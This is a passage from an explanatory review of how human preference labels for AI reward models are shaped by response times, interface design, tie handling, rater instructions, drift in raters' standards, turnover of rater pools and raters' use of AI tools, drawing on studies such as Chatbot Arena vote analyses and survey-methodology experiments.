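The time-based methods become unreliable if a timer changes the boundary and the developer doesn't allow for it. The table continues the example with v at 0.5. Its last row assumes that the boundary is 1, as the main analysis by Sawarni and colleagues does.

| | Boundary of 1 | Boundary of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of picking the better response | 73% | 62% |
| Average decision time | 0.92 | 0.24 |
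| Score difference from choices alone | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Value difference from choices and times | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The timer halves the difference that a developer estimates from choices alone and doubles the difference estimated from choices and response times together. If the same timer applies to everyone and lowers every boundary equally, both methods only rescale the scores. If only one vendor's raters have a strict timer, their preferences get too little weight under the first method. They get too much under the second, because a choice made in 20 seconds as time was running out looks like a strong preference.

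The recorded time also includes reading, which creates a second difficulty. Sawarni and colleagues note that researchers often treat the delay before a decision as constant for images, but that for text it may depend on what people have to read. Suppose a rater reads four words a second and then takes 20 seconds to decide. The two necklace responses total 409 words, so they would take about 122 seconds, while a pair totalling 100 words would take 45. A method that counted all of this as decision time would treat the preference between the necklace responses as little more than a third as strong as the preference between the shorter pair, although the rater spent 20 seconds deciding each time. Someone who reads two and a half words a second would take 184 seconds over the necklace pair and appear to have an even weaker preference. Protection against small errors in the assumed delay may not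 be enough when reading takes several times as long as deciding.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of these problems by using only the order of response times. The method sorts each rater's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to predict larger score differences for the faster ones. A slow reader's times are therefore compared only with each other. In simulations where raters worked at different speeds, the method matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training with 61% to 83% of the data.

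Response time was not a useful sign of how strong a preference was in MultiPref, a set of real preference labels, when the researchers compared times within each rater and among pairs of similar length. They suggest that this may be because MultiPref's raters also had to state how strong their preference was, rate separate qualities and give reasons, all of which added to the recorded time. Using agreement between raters as the sign of strength worked better and raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, by three percentage points. The reading data from de Langis and colleagues also suggest that time is a weak signal. Raters who disagreed, presumably more often on close pairs, spent only about 7% longer per word than raters who agreed.

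A strict limit would further weaken response time as a signal of difficulty. If one pair would take a rater four minutes and another eight, both will take three minutes under a three-minute limit, and sorting by time can't show which choice was harder. This probably happened in Wen and colleagues' reading task, where people used the full three minutes on both models' answers.

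## How far do the interface, the question and the instructions decide the label?

Survey researchers use the word "instrument" for everything a respondent sees while answering: the wording of the question, the answer options, the layout and the instructions. Decades of experiments have found that small changes to the instrument change the answers. For example, people respond differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television than when asked whether it should "allow" them. Answers about opinions are more sensitive to such changes than answers about facts. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) reviews this research and tests whether the same happens when people label text for machine learning.

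### Five screens for the same posts

Kern and colleagues recruited 917 people in the United States and randomly assigned each to one of five screen designs. All five groups read the same definitions and labelled the same 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, and a tweet could be both. Three people in each group labelled each tweet, and nobody labelled more than 50. The researchers then trained BERT, a small language model, on each group's labels and tested the five classifiers on labels from all the designs combined. The accuracy in the table is the average of two figures, a classifier's accuracy on tweets with the label and its accuracy on tweets without it.

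| Screen design | Labelled offensive | Labelled hateful | Accuracy, offensive | Accuracy, hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Two screens per tweet, offence first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| All tweets for hate, then all for offence | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
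| All tweets for offence, then all for hate | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

The choice of screen moved each share by about seven points, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. If a tenth of the variation in labels comes from lasting differences between raters, the standard error of a gap between two groups is a little under two points. By the same calculation, the 1.4-point effect of asking about hate first on consecutive screens (29.6% against 28.2%) could easily be chance. Kern and colleagues report this effect as highly significant (t = 5.93), but treating all 18,000 labels as independent gives a t-value of only about 2. Accounting for the many labels each person supplied would normally lower it further.

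Raters gave the fewest labels of both kinds on the single screen. Kern and colleagues suspect it is also the most common design, because it needs the fewest clicks. Raters may have ticked the first box that applied and moved on, but that doesn't explain why they also labelled the smallest share of tweets as hateful, since hate speech was the first option. Seeing both categories together may instead have made them look harder for the difference. The researchers couldn't separate these explanations, and they write that they should have included a version with the options reversed.

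In an earlier experiment that Kern and colleagues summarise, a single screen had the opposite effect on offensive language. Raters gave that label to 40.0% of tweets on a single screen, and to 35.4% or 33.8% when the task took two screens. Asking about hate speech first instead of second raised the share of tweets labelled as hate speech by 7.3 points, compared with 1.4 points in the later study. Layout can matter, but a developer can predict little about the direction or size of its effect from these two experiments.

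Raters in the last two groups went through their tweets twice. They labelled 59.0% of tweets offensive when asked about offensive language in the first pass and 54.4% when asked in the second. Kern and colleagues suggest that boredom or fatigue made the second-pass labels worse, but they haven't tested this. Someone who has already called a tweet hateful may also see less need to call it offensive.

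### Did the classifiers learn the screen design?

The classifiers' accuracy differed by three points at most, but the differences were clearer in their individual predictions. Kern and colleagues measured agreement between these predictions with Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa. On offensive language, the four classifiers trained on separate-screen labels agreed closely with one another (0.86 to 0.90) but less with the classifier trained on single-screen labels (0.68 to 0.75).

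The majority labels of those four groups had agreed at only 0.70 to 0.74. Training therefore seems to have removed much of the random disagreement between small groups of raters but not the difference between one screen and several, as would be expected if that difference were systematic. The pattern did not appear for hate speech, where all five classifiers agreed about equally.

It's harder to say how much of the remaining disagreement came from the screen designs. No two groups used the same design, so the experiment doesn't measure how far two classifiers differ when only the raters change. Classifiers also did no better on test labels from the design they were trained on than on labels from the other designs.

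A general reluctance to tick a box would mostly cancel out in a preference label, as strictness does. The order of questions is a bigger concern. Many projects ask raters about accuracy, style or safety as well as their overall preference, and a rater who has just compared two responses for accuracy may give accuracy more weight when choosing between them overall. This is an inference from the tweet experiments, but a project could easily test it by asking a random half of raters for their overall preference first.

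### A new tool for comparing summaries

Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, studied a task much closer to preference labelling. Six trained raters at Google had spent six months choosing the best of five summaries of a document. The researchers interviewed them about the interface, then built a new one with more readable text and a highlighter that marked any word a rater selected everywhere it appeared in the document and the summaries.

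Agreement on the best summary fell from an average kappa of 0.59 to 0.46 with the new highlighter interface. This doesn't show that the highlighter made judgments worse, because the task changed too. With the new interface, raters ranked as many of the top summaries as they liked, and each interface had its own batch of 500 documents. Raters were also new to the tool, and agreement recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 annotations.

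One rater selected 509 words with the highlighter and another selected none. The rater who never used it was the only one whose average agreement with colleagues didn't fall, though that rater had agreed with the others least to begin with. All six still wrote that the feature was useful. Gooding and colleagues suspect that employees may feel they have to praise a new tool, so developers testing an interface should look at how raters use it as well as what they say about it.

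### Do people choose the response they rate higher?

Developers can ask raters to score each response or to choose between two. In principle, the scores should predict the choice. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected both kinds of judgment on responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open model. People scored single responses from 1 to 7 and, in a separate task, picked one response from a pair or marked the two "equal". The two kinds of judgment disagreed on 58% of 500 pairs.

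That figure includes every pair in which only one of the two methods gave a tie, so it doesn't show that most preferences reversed. Someone might score both responses 6 and then pick the slightly better one, which is consistent but still counts as a disagreement. Equal scores must have been common, because about 80% of the scores were above 4 and many were the maximum of 7. For comparison, two people who each picked one of the three answers at random would disagree 67% of the time.

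Some of the disagreement would have occurred without any change of format. Bansal and colleagues found that one person's choices matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, even with half a point for cases where only one side said "equal". The effect of the format itself is therefore smaller than the headline 58%, but we can't tell from that figure how much smaller. The format could plausibly matter because people tended to give higher scores to responses packed with information, but favoured accuracy when they saw two responses together. An error may be easier to notice next to a response that doesn't contain it.

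The format also affected which system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on choices, and used each to pick the best of several Alpaca responses. When people judged the results by choosing, the choice-trained version improved on Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 points and the score-trained version by 5.3. When people gave scores instead, the choice-trained version improved by 4 points and the score-trained version by 5. The six-point advantage disappeared, but the one-point reversal is too small to mean much. Both reward models learned from GPT-3.5 labels because the human dataset was too small for training, so only the final judgments are evidence about people.

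### What happens to a tie?

Bansal and colleagues removed the "equal" pairs before they trained the choice-based reward model, since the usual training objective needs a winner. An extension of the Bradley-Terry model, by Rao and Kupper, gives ties a place. If d is the difference in score between A and B, and t is how large an advantage a rater needs before choosing, then

P(rater picks A) = σ(d − t)

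P(rater picks B) = σ(−d − t)

and the rest of the probability goes to a tie. Take the necklace example, where the short response is 0.4 points better, and suppose t is 0.5. The rater picks the short response 47.5% of the time, the long one 28.9% of the time, and "equal" 23.6% of the time. After a developer discards the ties, the short response has 62% of the remaining labels. An ordinary reward model would infer a difference of about 0.5 points instead of 0.4.

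Dropping ties does little harm if every rater has the same threshold for calling two responses equal, because it stretches most differences by a similar amount. But thresholds probably vary. Suppose two raters each judge 100 pairs, and one says "equal" 40 times and the other 5 times. After the ties are dropped, the second rater supplies 95 of the 155 remaining labels, or 61%, and has correspondingly more influence on the reward model. Removing the tie button would give them equal influence, but the first rater would then have to settle 40 close calls, perhaps by habit or by which side a response is on.

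Another option is to keep the ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) tests this for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the models worse at translation and summarisation. Versions of DPO based on the Rao-Kupper model, or on a similar model by Davidson, used the same pairs without that loss, and the resulting models also stayed closer to the starting model.

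*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) also reports benefits from modelling ties, but lists as a limitation that it lacks a real human-labelled dataset with ties, which is expensive to collect. Both papers are about using ties that a developer already has, not about whether offering the tie button changes what people choose on the remaining pairs. Testing that would take an experiment that randomly gives the button to some raters and not others.

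### Teaching raters to follow the formula

Researchers usually respond to a mismatch between raters and the training formula by changing the formula. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change how the raters judge. They used a simple video game in which a vehicle moves across a grid to a goal, and people compared short sections of two routes. Two formulas give different answers about which section is better:

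- Partial return adds up the points scored within the section.
- Regret measures how many points the driver gave up compared with the best possible driving.

Suppose each move loses a point, each coin earns one and the goal earns 50. The vehicle starts ten moves from the goal, so its best possible score is 40. One driver makes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins, for a partial return of −1. Another makes three moves straight towards the goal, for a partial return of −3. The first driver does better by partial return, but is now 13 moves from the goal and can finish with at most 36 points, while the second can still reach 40. The first driver's regret is 4 and the second's is 0, so the second does better by regret.

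Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught everyone the points system and then tried three ways of getting people to choose by one formula, either partial return or regret. They displayed its value beside each section, trained people to calculate it, or reworded the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" For partial return, they instead asked which path had better immediate outcomes, and for regret, they asked which path reflected better decision-making.

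| Intervention | People per group | Labels moved towards partial return? | Labels moved towards regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures shown on screen | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training in the same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | Yes | No |
| New question | 9 | Slightly | Too little to rule out chance |

The displayed figures worked even though nobody told people to use them. Showing them is only a demonstration, since a developer who could calculate the true value of each response wouldn't need raters. Training is more practical, but learning to calculate regret seems to have tired people. Those who learned it before moving to a new game reported more trouble concentrating than those who learned partial return. The untrained group also judged much as the regret formula predicts, which left less room for improvement.

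The evidence on wording is weak. In a second version of the game, with tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place, neither of two new questions clearly moved people towards the formula it was meant to encourage, and one, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", moved them towards a different one. The main tests also counted labels rather than people as the sample, so with nine or ten people in a group, one or two unusual raters could produce a significant result, as in the emoji study.

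### Should people adapt to the algorithm?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that their changes to the labelling process affect how people express their preferences but not the preferences themselves. Every training method has to assume something about how a label relates to what the rater wants, and it can recover what raters want more accurately if their labels fit that assumption. Even if a perfect description of human choice existed, it might be too complicated to use, so asking raters to follow a simpler rule could still make sense.

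In the game, the distinction between what people want and what they express is clear, because the researchers gave everyone the same points to care about. The distinction is much less clear when someone compares two answers about necklaces. A rater who learns to judge answers by counting the factors they consider might come to think a 356-word answer is better. The rater's training would then have changed the preference the label is supposed to record.

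A better fit between labels and formula can also be misleading. If a developer trained raters always to choose the shorter response, a reward model could predict their labels almost perfectly without learning anything about quality. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues checked for this by testing whether the rewards they learned led to good driving under the true points system. In one case, people trained to use partial return followed that formula much more closely than the untrained group, but rewards learned from their labels produced good driving less often. The researchers attribute this to a technical limit on what partial return can reveal about rewards. The same check can't be run on labels for chatbot responses, because they have no true points system.

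The objection doesn't rule out every intervention, because there may be no neutral question. When asked "Which do you prefer?", each rater has to pick a criterion, and different raters may pick different ones. Telling raters which criterion to use is reasonable when they are judging on the designers' behalf, but much harder to defend when the labels are meant to give the public a say, because the developer would be deciding in advance what the public may base its judgment on.

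These formulas differ mainly when people judge a sequence of decisions. Most preference labels for language models concern a single response, where the formulas largely agree. The difference could matter when raters compare whole conversations or long tasks by AI agents. Suppose one agent fixes three small bugs while another spends the same time finding the cause of all of them. The first may have achieved more so far, but raters asked only "Which did better?" don't know whether to reward the results or the approach.

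### People who know they are training an AI

Instructions may also tell raters what their labels are for. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) studied this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing, so a player who cares only about money should accept any offer.

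Participants responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10. Those who learned that their answers would train an AI rejected more offers of $3 or less than those who didn't. In a second experiment, people did the same when they knew that only others would meet the AI. They gave up very little by rejecting these offers, because the bonus was 5% of one randomly chosen round, or at most 15 cents for an offer of $3.

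The people training an AI also saw a webcam icon and a reminder in every round, and the control group saw neither. The icon could make people feel watched and so care more about acting fairly, whatever they believed about AI training. A control group that saw the icon with a different explanation would help separate the effect of feeling watched from the effect of believing they were training an AI.

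For *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), Treiman, Ho and Kool ran five experiments and invited people back to play again, this time telling them that their answers would not train an AI. People who had trained one earlier kept to their changed behaviour. The researchers interpret this as a habit, but the participants may also have wanted to be consistent, or have settled on a view of what was fair. If the same happens with preference labels, telling experienced raters that the next batch is not for training would not be enough to recover their ordinary preferences.

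Why people do this is uncertain. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), the researchers didn't ask participants about their motives, and one of them, Wouter Kool, said that people might not be thinking about future consequences at all. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports three follow-up experiments in which people trained an AI to respond to offers. People rejected low offers even though accepting them would have earned more money immediately and taught the AI to accept them later, when a human proposer could profit. The researchers conclude that participants relied on intuition, but people could also think carefully and decide that they value fairness more than a few cents.

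The ultimatum game involves money and a well-known norm of fairness, so its results may not carry over to comparisons of text. But a similar effect is easy to imagine. Someone might enjoy a chatbot's flattering comments on their poem but pick the blunt response because they think an AI should be honest. Someone who believes the choice only affects what they see next might pick the flattery. Both labels are sincere, but a developer who mixes labels from paid raters with clicks from ordinary users may be combining judgments about how an AI should behave with choices about what people want to see.

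### Preference collection as a survey

D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth argue in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (2026) that preference collection is partly a survey, because it gathers and combines people's judgments, and partly content moderation, because the result determines what a model may write. They concentrate on how developers select and instruct raters. Their main complaint is that developers tell raters in advance what good behaviour is, filter out or merge disagreements, and then present the labels as human preferences.

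Instructions of this kind can have a much larger effect than the layout of a screen. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, for example, raters agreed far more when they had detailed guidelines than when they gave their own opinions. High agreement in a preference dataset may therefore show only that raters followed the guidelines, not that people in general share the view.

D'Alonzo and colleagues find that current practice falls short of survey standards in four areas. Construct validity is whether a question measures what it is supposed to measure, such as helpfulness instead of length. Population definition specifies whom the raters represent. Aggregation is how the developer turns several people's answers into one label, and interpretation is what the developer claims the labels show. A pollster who reported that 60% of people supported a policy, without giving the question or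 saying who was asked, would fail on at least the first two.

The comparison has limits, because a representative sample wouldn't help when raters stand in for the designers. The standards for content moderation, which require the rules to be open to scrutiny, fit that case better. D'Alonzo and colleagues conclude that current practice does poorly on this too, because the rules are embedded deep in the training process.

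Researchers who closely read OpenAI's public reports and documentation since 2017 judged the disclosures too thin for outsiders to assess whose values a model reflects. This evidence can show what outsiders are able to check, but not how carefully the company designs its questions in private, and other developers may disclose more or less. Publishing the exact question, the answer options, the instructions and a description of the rater pool would take little work compared with collecting the labels, and would let other researchers repeat the task with different questions or instructions.

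## What happens when the raters or their standards change?

A developer can keep the screen and the instructions the same for a year and still get different labels. Some raters leave and others join, which changes the mix of stable rater effects. The raters who stay may also come to expect more. A change in the same raters' standards over weeks or months is called drift.

The table shows a change in the pool on its own, using the two answers about necklaces (the numbers are invented).

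| | Picks the short response | Share of labels in January | Share of labels in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced raters | 70% | 80% | 20% |
| New raters | 45% | 20% | 80% |

The short response wins 65% of the labels in January and 50% in June, although every rater judges exactly as before. In general, let w be a group's share of the labels and p how often it picks the short response, with a prime for the later month. The change in the average is then the total of two sums over the groups:

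change in average = Σ (w′ − w) × p + Σ w′ × (p′ − p)

The first sum is the effect of the new mix of raters, here −15 points. The second is drift, here zero. If the new raters had also moved from 45% to 50%, drift would have added 4 points and the June average would have been 54%. A developer who sees only monthly averages can't separate the two sums, and when they have opposite signs, the average can stay steady even if both are large.

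### Votes on models that did not change

Users often complain that a chatbot has got worse. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested whether the users had changed instead. They used votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where a visitor writes a prompt and reads answers from two models. The visitor can vote for either answer, call it a tie or say that both are bad, and sees the models' names only after voting.

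The researchers kept 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 in which neither model changed over the period. These "frozen" models were either dated versions that the vendor published as fixed or open models with fixed weights, and they formed 2,231 different pairs.

Across all votes on the site, the share saying "both are bad" rose only slightly, from 19.4% in the first month to 20.6% in the last. Over the same period, the models improved enough that one from the last month would be expected to score about 78% against one from the first. When Chen and colleagues compared each pair of frozen models only with itself over time, the share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average share of 17.1%. Voters judged 14 pairs often in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose in all 14, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The site-wide share stayed nearly level because better models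 and harsher voting roughly cancelled out.

The researchers then tested whether votes on other models could correct for the rise. For each of 18 frozen models with at least 10,000 votes, they estimated how much the share of "both are bad" votes had risen month by month on pairs without that model, and subtracted this from the share on the model's own pairs. For example, if the share rose by 8 points on one model's pairs and by 7 points on all the others, the correction would leave a rise of 1 point specific to that model.

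Before the correction, the share rose by an average of 1.40 points a month per model, and it rose significantly for 17 of the 18 models. After the correction, the average rise was 0.19 points a month. The share still rose significantly for three models and fell significantly for one. Someone who tracked each model separately would have concluded that 17 of them were getting worse, when nearly all of the change was common to the whole site.

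The correction works whatever caused the shared rise. If everyone had started asking harder questions, or a new page layout had drawn attention to the "both are bad" button, the share would also have risen on every pair, and the subtraction would have removed the increase. The correction therefore helps compare models, but it doesn't show that people's standards rose.

### New voters, harder prompts or higher standards?

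New voters can't account for the whole rise in "both are bad" votes. Among 24,508 voters who returned over at least a month, the share of these votes rose by 1.90 percentage points a month when the researchers compared each voter's earlier and later votes. It rose by 2.30 points when they compared the same voter's verdicts on the same pair, though that figure rests on only 11,642 votes. The chance that a newcomer's first vote would be "both are bad" also rose, by 1.25 points a month.

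The log identifies each voter by network address. Many people in an office or university may share one address, so some of the apparent change within a voter could come from new people on the same network. An experienced voter who gets a new address looks like a newcomer, which could make newcomers seem harsher than they are. These problems make the exact figures less certain, but they would have to be very common to produce the whole pattern.

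Changes in the prompts are harder to rule out as an explanation because the log doesn't contain their text. It does record their language, whether they involved code or maths, and seven difficulty tags assigned by a language model. Adjusting for these lowered the monthly rise only from 1.71 to 1.63 points. The rise was 1.30 points on easy English prompts with a single question and answer. The best test would use identical prompts. The closest substitute was a set of votes on prompts that LMSYS, which ran the site, had marked as frequently repeated. The rise in that set was 1.61 points, but it had so few votes that the true figure could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 3.5.

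People who use chatbots for months learn what the chatbots do well and may start asking for things they do badly. The tags could miss that change, and comparing each voter's votes over time doesn't rule it out, because the same voter can start writing harder prompts. Llama 3 70B's answers also grew by about 6% a month although its weights were fixed, which suggests that something other than the voters changed, probably its settings or the questions. Among pairs of models whose answers stayed about the same length, the share of "both are bad" votes still rose by 1.16 points a month.

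Chen and colleagues estimate that unrecorded features of the prompts could explain the whole rise only if a full description of the prompts accounted for about 23% of the variation in votes. The recorded features account for 2%. They point out that even a full description would leave most of the variation in individual votes unexplained. That would still be true at 23%, so prompts remain a possible explanation. The evidence favours a real change in the voters, but how much the prompts contributed is unknown.

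Even if the voters did change, there are two possible reasons. In the researchers' model, a voter perceives the answers as having quality q_A and q_B, and has a threshold r for what is acceptable. The voter says that both are bad when

max(q_A, q_B) < r

If a voter thinks two answers are worth 6 and 7 out of 10 and will accept anything worth at least 5, the voter picks the better one. If the voter's threshold rises to 8, the voter rejects both. The voter might also reject both with the threshold still at 5, after learning to spot mistakes and deciding the same answers are worth only 3 and 4. We therefore can't tell from the votes alone whether voters expect more or read more closely.

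Seeing better AI elsewhere is a plausible cause of either change. However, the average strength of the models on the site rose almost linearly over time, so anything else that grew steadily over those months fits the data equally well. Voters were no harsher just after seeing a strong model, so there was no sign of a short-term contrast effect. The log ends in August 2024, so it can't show whether much stronger models have raised standards further.

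### Did the choice between two answers drift too?

A higher threshold affects whether raters call an answer acceptable, but, like strictness, it should mostly cancel out when they choose between two answers. The votes fit this expectation. In 2024, people who picked a winner chose the stronger model 66.5% of the time, with no upward or downward trend. Because of sampling error, a change of about two points either way over those seven months could have gone undetected, but "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share fell in the first months of the data, which begin in May 2023, but those months had few votes and few models.

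This is good evidence that voters didn't become worse at telling strong models from weak ones. It is weaker evidence that their tastes stayed the same, because the figure combines all the pairs. If voters had come to prefer shorter answers, strong models with long answers would have lost votes and strong models with short answers would have gained them, but the overall share could still have stayed at 66.5%.

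Stricter voters can also change the ratings without changing which model they prefer. Chen and colleagues count a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model when calculating ratings. Suppose 64% of votes pick a winner and the stronger model wins two-thirds of those. With the other votes counted as half-wins, it scores 61%, a Bradley-Terry lead of 0.43. If more "both are bad" votes reduce the share that pick a winner to 50%, its score falls to 58% and its lead to 0.34. The ratings move closer together even though the stronger model still wins two-thirds of the votes that pick a winner.

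### Subtracting drift from the scores of research ideas

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, measured drift with a single repeated item. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to score seven research ideas from 0 to 10, and to do so again a few weeks later. An AI system had written six of the ideas. The seventh, the control, summarized a published paper close to the rater's field. It was the same both times, and no rater knew it would be repeated.

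Between the two waves, the researchers tuned an AI evaluator to predict the human scores from the first one. The evaluator then chose six ideas for each person from the same pool of 100 as before. If the tuning worked, people should have liked the second selection better, and at first they seemed to, because the average score of the AI ideas rose by 0.29 points. But the average score of the unchanged control rose by 0.44. The researchers subtracted one change from the other, a method called difference-in-differences:

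(change in AI ideas) − (change in control) = 0.29 − 0.44 = −0.15

With unrounded figures the result was −0.156. If the control's gain measures how much more generous the raters had become, AI ideas of constant quality should also have gained 0.44 points. They gained less, so the apparent improvement disappeared.

The control's gain and the adjusted result are both uncertain. The 95% range for the control's gain runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so the raters may not have become more generous at all. The range for the adjusted result runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so there could have been a real improvement larger than the raw scores suggested. Individual scores were also unstable. The researchers estimate that one person's score for the same idea has to move by about 4.4 points before the change is clearly more than noise.

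The method also assumes that the AI ideas would have drifted by the same amount as the control, and other results in the study cast doubt on that. On average, 2.78 of the six AI ideas that a person saw in the second wave had also been in the first. Among the ideas that appeared in only one wave, the second selection scored 0.57 points higher than the first. If the published averages give every idea equal weight, the repeated AI ideas must have stayed about level, since

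(3.22 × 0.57 + 2.78 × 0) / 6 ≈ 0.31

is already slightly more than the overall gain of 0.29. So the unchanged human idea seems to have gained almost half a point while the unchanged AI ideas gained nothing. In a separate test, 24 other people rated the same seven ideas twice, and their scores rose by only 0.13 points, which could easily be chance.

The measured improvement depends on the reference used. The newly selected AI ideas improved by 0.12 points relative to the human-written control, but by more than half a point relative to the repeated AI ideas. The difference may arise because a human idea looks better to someone who has just read a dozen AI ideas. If so, subtracting this contrast effect from the AI ideas' scores would be a mistake.

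A change of raters may also have affected the results. The evaluator learned from the scores of 41 faculty members, but only 21 of the 63 people in the final sample were faculty, so most of the people who judged the new selection had contributed nothing to the tuning. If junior researchers like different ideas, the tuning might not have helped them even if nobody's standards changed.

The raters in this study became more generous, if they changed at all, while Chatbot Arena's voters became harsher. A developer therefore can't assume which way ratings will drift and correct for it without measuring it. In both studies, relative judgments looked steadier than absolute ones. Zhang and colleagues found no significant change in how much weight people gave to qualities such as originality and clarity when they scored an idea overall.

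### Can a reward model predict new raters?

Developers have long checked whether a reward model can predict the choices of raters whose labels it was not trained on. OpenAI ran an early test for InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). It divided its raters into five groups, trained a reward model on four groups' labels and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been left out once. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters whose labels were used in training and 69.6% of the choices of held-out raters.

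A loss of about three points is small, but the held-out raters came from the same pool as the others. The test is therefore a good guide to what happens when a few raters leave and the developer hires similar people, but a much weaker guide to what happens when the work moves to another country or profession. The average can also hide a larger loss on some prompts. If the new raters differed only on sensitive topics, and those made up a tenth of the prompts, the same overall loss would mean a loss of about 28 points on those topics.

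Later studies compare more varied groups. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender. They then trained versions of seven models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Text from models trained on women's ratings was 3.5 percentage points less toxic than text from models trained on men's ratings. Emotional awareness scores were about 5 points higher when models were trained on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives', or on White people's ratings instead of Black people's.

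These effects are modest. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 24 points compared with no training, about seven times the difference between men's and women's ratings. The researchers used DPO, so they compared finished models rather than reward models. They had another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, score the results. Conservative and Black raters had given the original responses higher marks for emotional awareness, so they might not agree with GPT-4o-mini about which trained model is more emotionally aware. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of raters changes the model, but not that one group's ratings produce a better model.

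Raters' age may affect their preferences more than their politics or ethnicity does. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models in conversation. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans under 35 and tenth among British people aged 55 and over. Older people also declared more ties (12.5% against 9.7% for the youngest group), so an older pool of raters would yield fewer usable labels if the developer discarded ties.

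Chance accounts for some of these shifts, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to tell apart. But chance should affect all three comparisons, so it probably doesn't explain why the shifts by age were about twice as large. A more serious problem is that people chose their own topics. If younger people asked for different kinds of help, they may have preferred different models because of their prompts rather than their tastes. In the experiment by Ali and colleagues, by contrast, all the groups rated responses from the same set.

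Some studies find little difference between groups. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which tested models on marketing ideas, found that raters aged 25 to 64 rated the models in broadly similar ways. The youngest and oldest groups differed more, but each supplied fewer than 200 judgments. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) had 550 raters choose the better action in a set of scenarios, and all demographic groups chose actions that showed a given trait about equally often. Groups with similar overall rates can still disagree about individual scenarios, so this result doesn't show that one group could replace another.

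### When a vendor replaces its raters

The pool of raters can change within days. In November 2025, Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* reported that the data vendor Mercor had ended a large project for Meta. More than 5,000 people had worked on it at its peak, and several said they had expected it to last until the end of the year. Some of those who lost the work said Mercor then offered them a similar project at lower pay. Mercor told Business Insider that the information was "inaccurate" but declined to say which details it disputed.

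If the same raters accept a new offer with lower pay, only the pay and perhaps the instructions change. But raters with better options are more likely to refuse, and they may be the most skilled. Lower pay could therefore change the average label by affecting who stays as well as how carefully they work.

New raters may also have little time to prepare. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a Chinese feature, describes a worker under the pseudonym Katya. Mercor paused her first project two days after she started and later cancelled it. A few days after that, it offered her a job rating conversations between a chatbot and its users, with a video briefing 45 minutes after she signed the contract. It was a Sunday evening, and she worked until she had to sleep because she was afraid of losing this job too.

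Her labels from that night would combine the effects of a new rater, a short briefing and a long shift. Both news reports show that sudden turnover happens, but neither compares labels from before and after a change of staff, so we can't tell from them how turnover affects a reward model. Having outgoing and incoming raters judge some of the same pairs would directly measure how their labels differ.

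### Labels that an AI helped to make

When a rater asks a chatbot which response is better, the chatbot in effect replaces the rater. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) reports that contractors lost their places on ChatGPT projects after using AI to complete evaluation tasks. The project's rules banned ChatGPT, the writing aid Grammarly and tools for detecting AI text. The report is evidence that some raters do this on real projects, but it doesn't reliably indicate how many.

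Most of the systematic evidence concerns written answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free-text answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed at least one answer that a language model seemed to have written. That figure doesn't measure how many workers use AI. For that, the paper cites a 2023 estimate that 30 to 40% of workers relied on language models to produce text, and a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on Prolific admitted using them for open-ended questions. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

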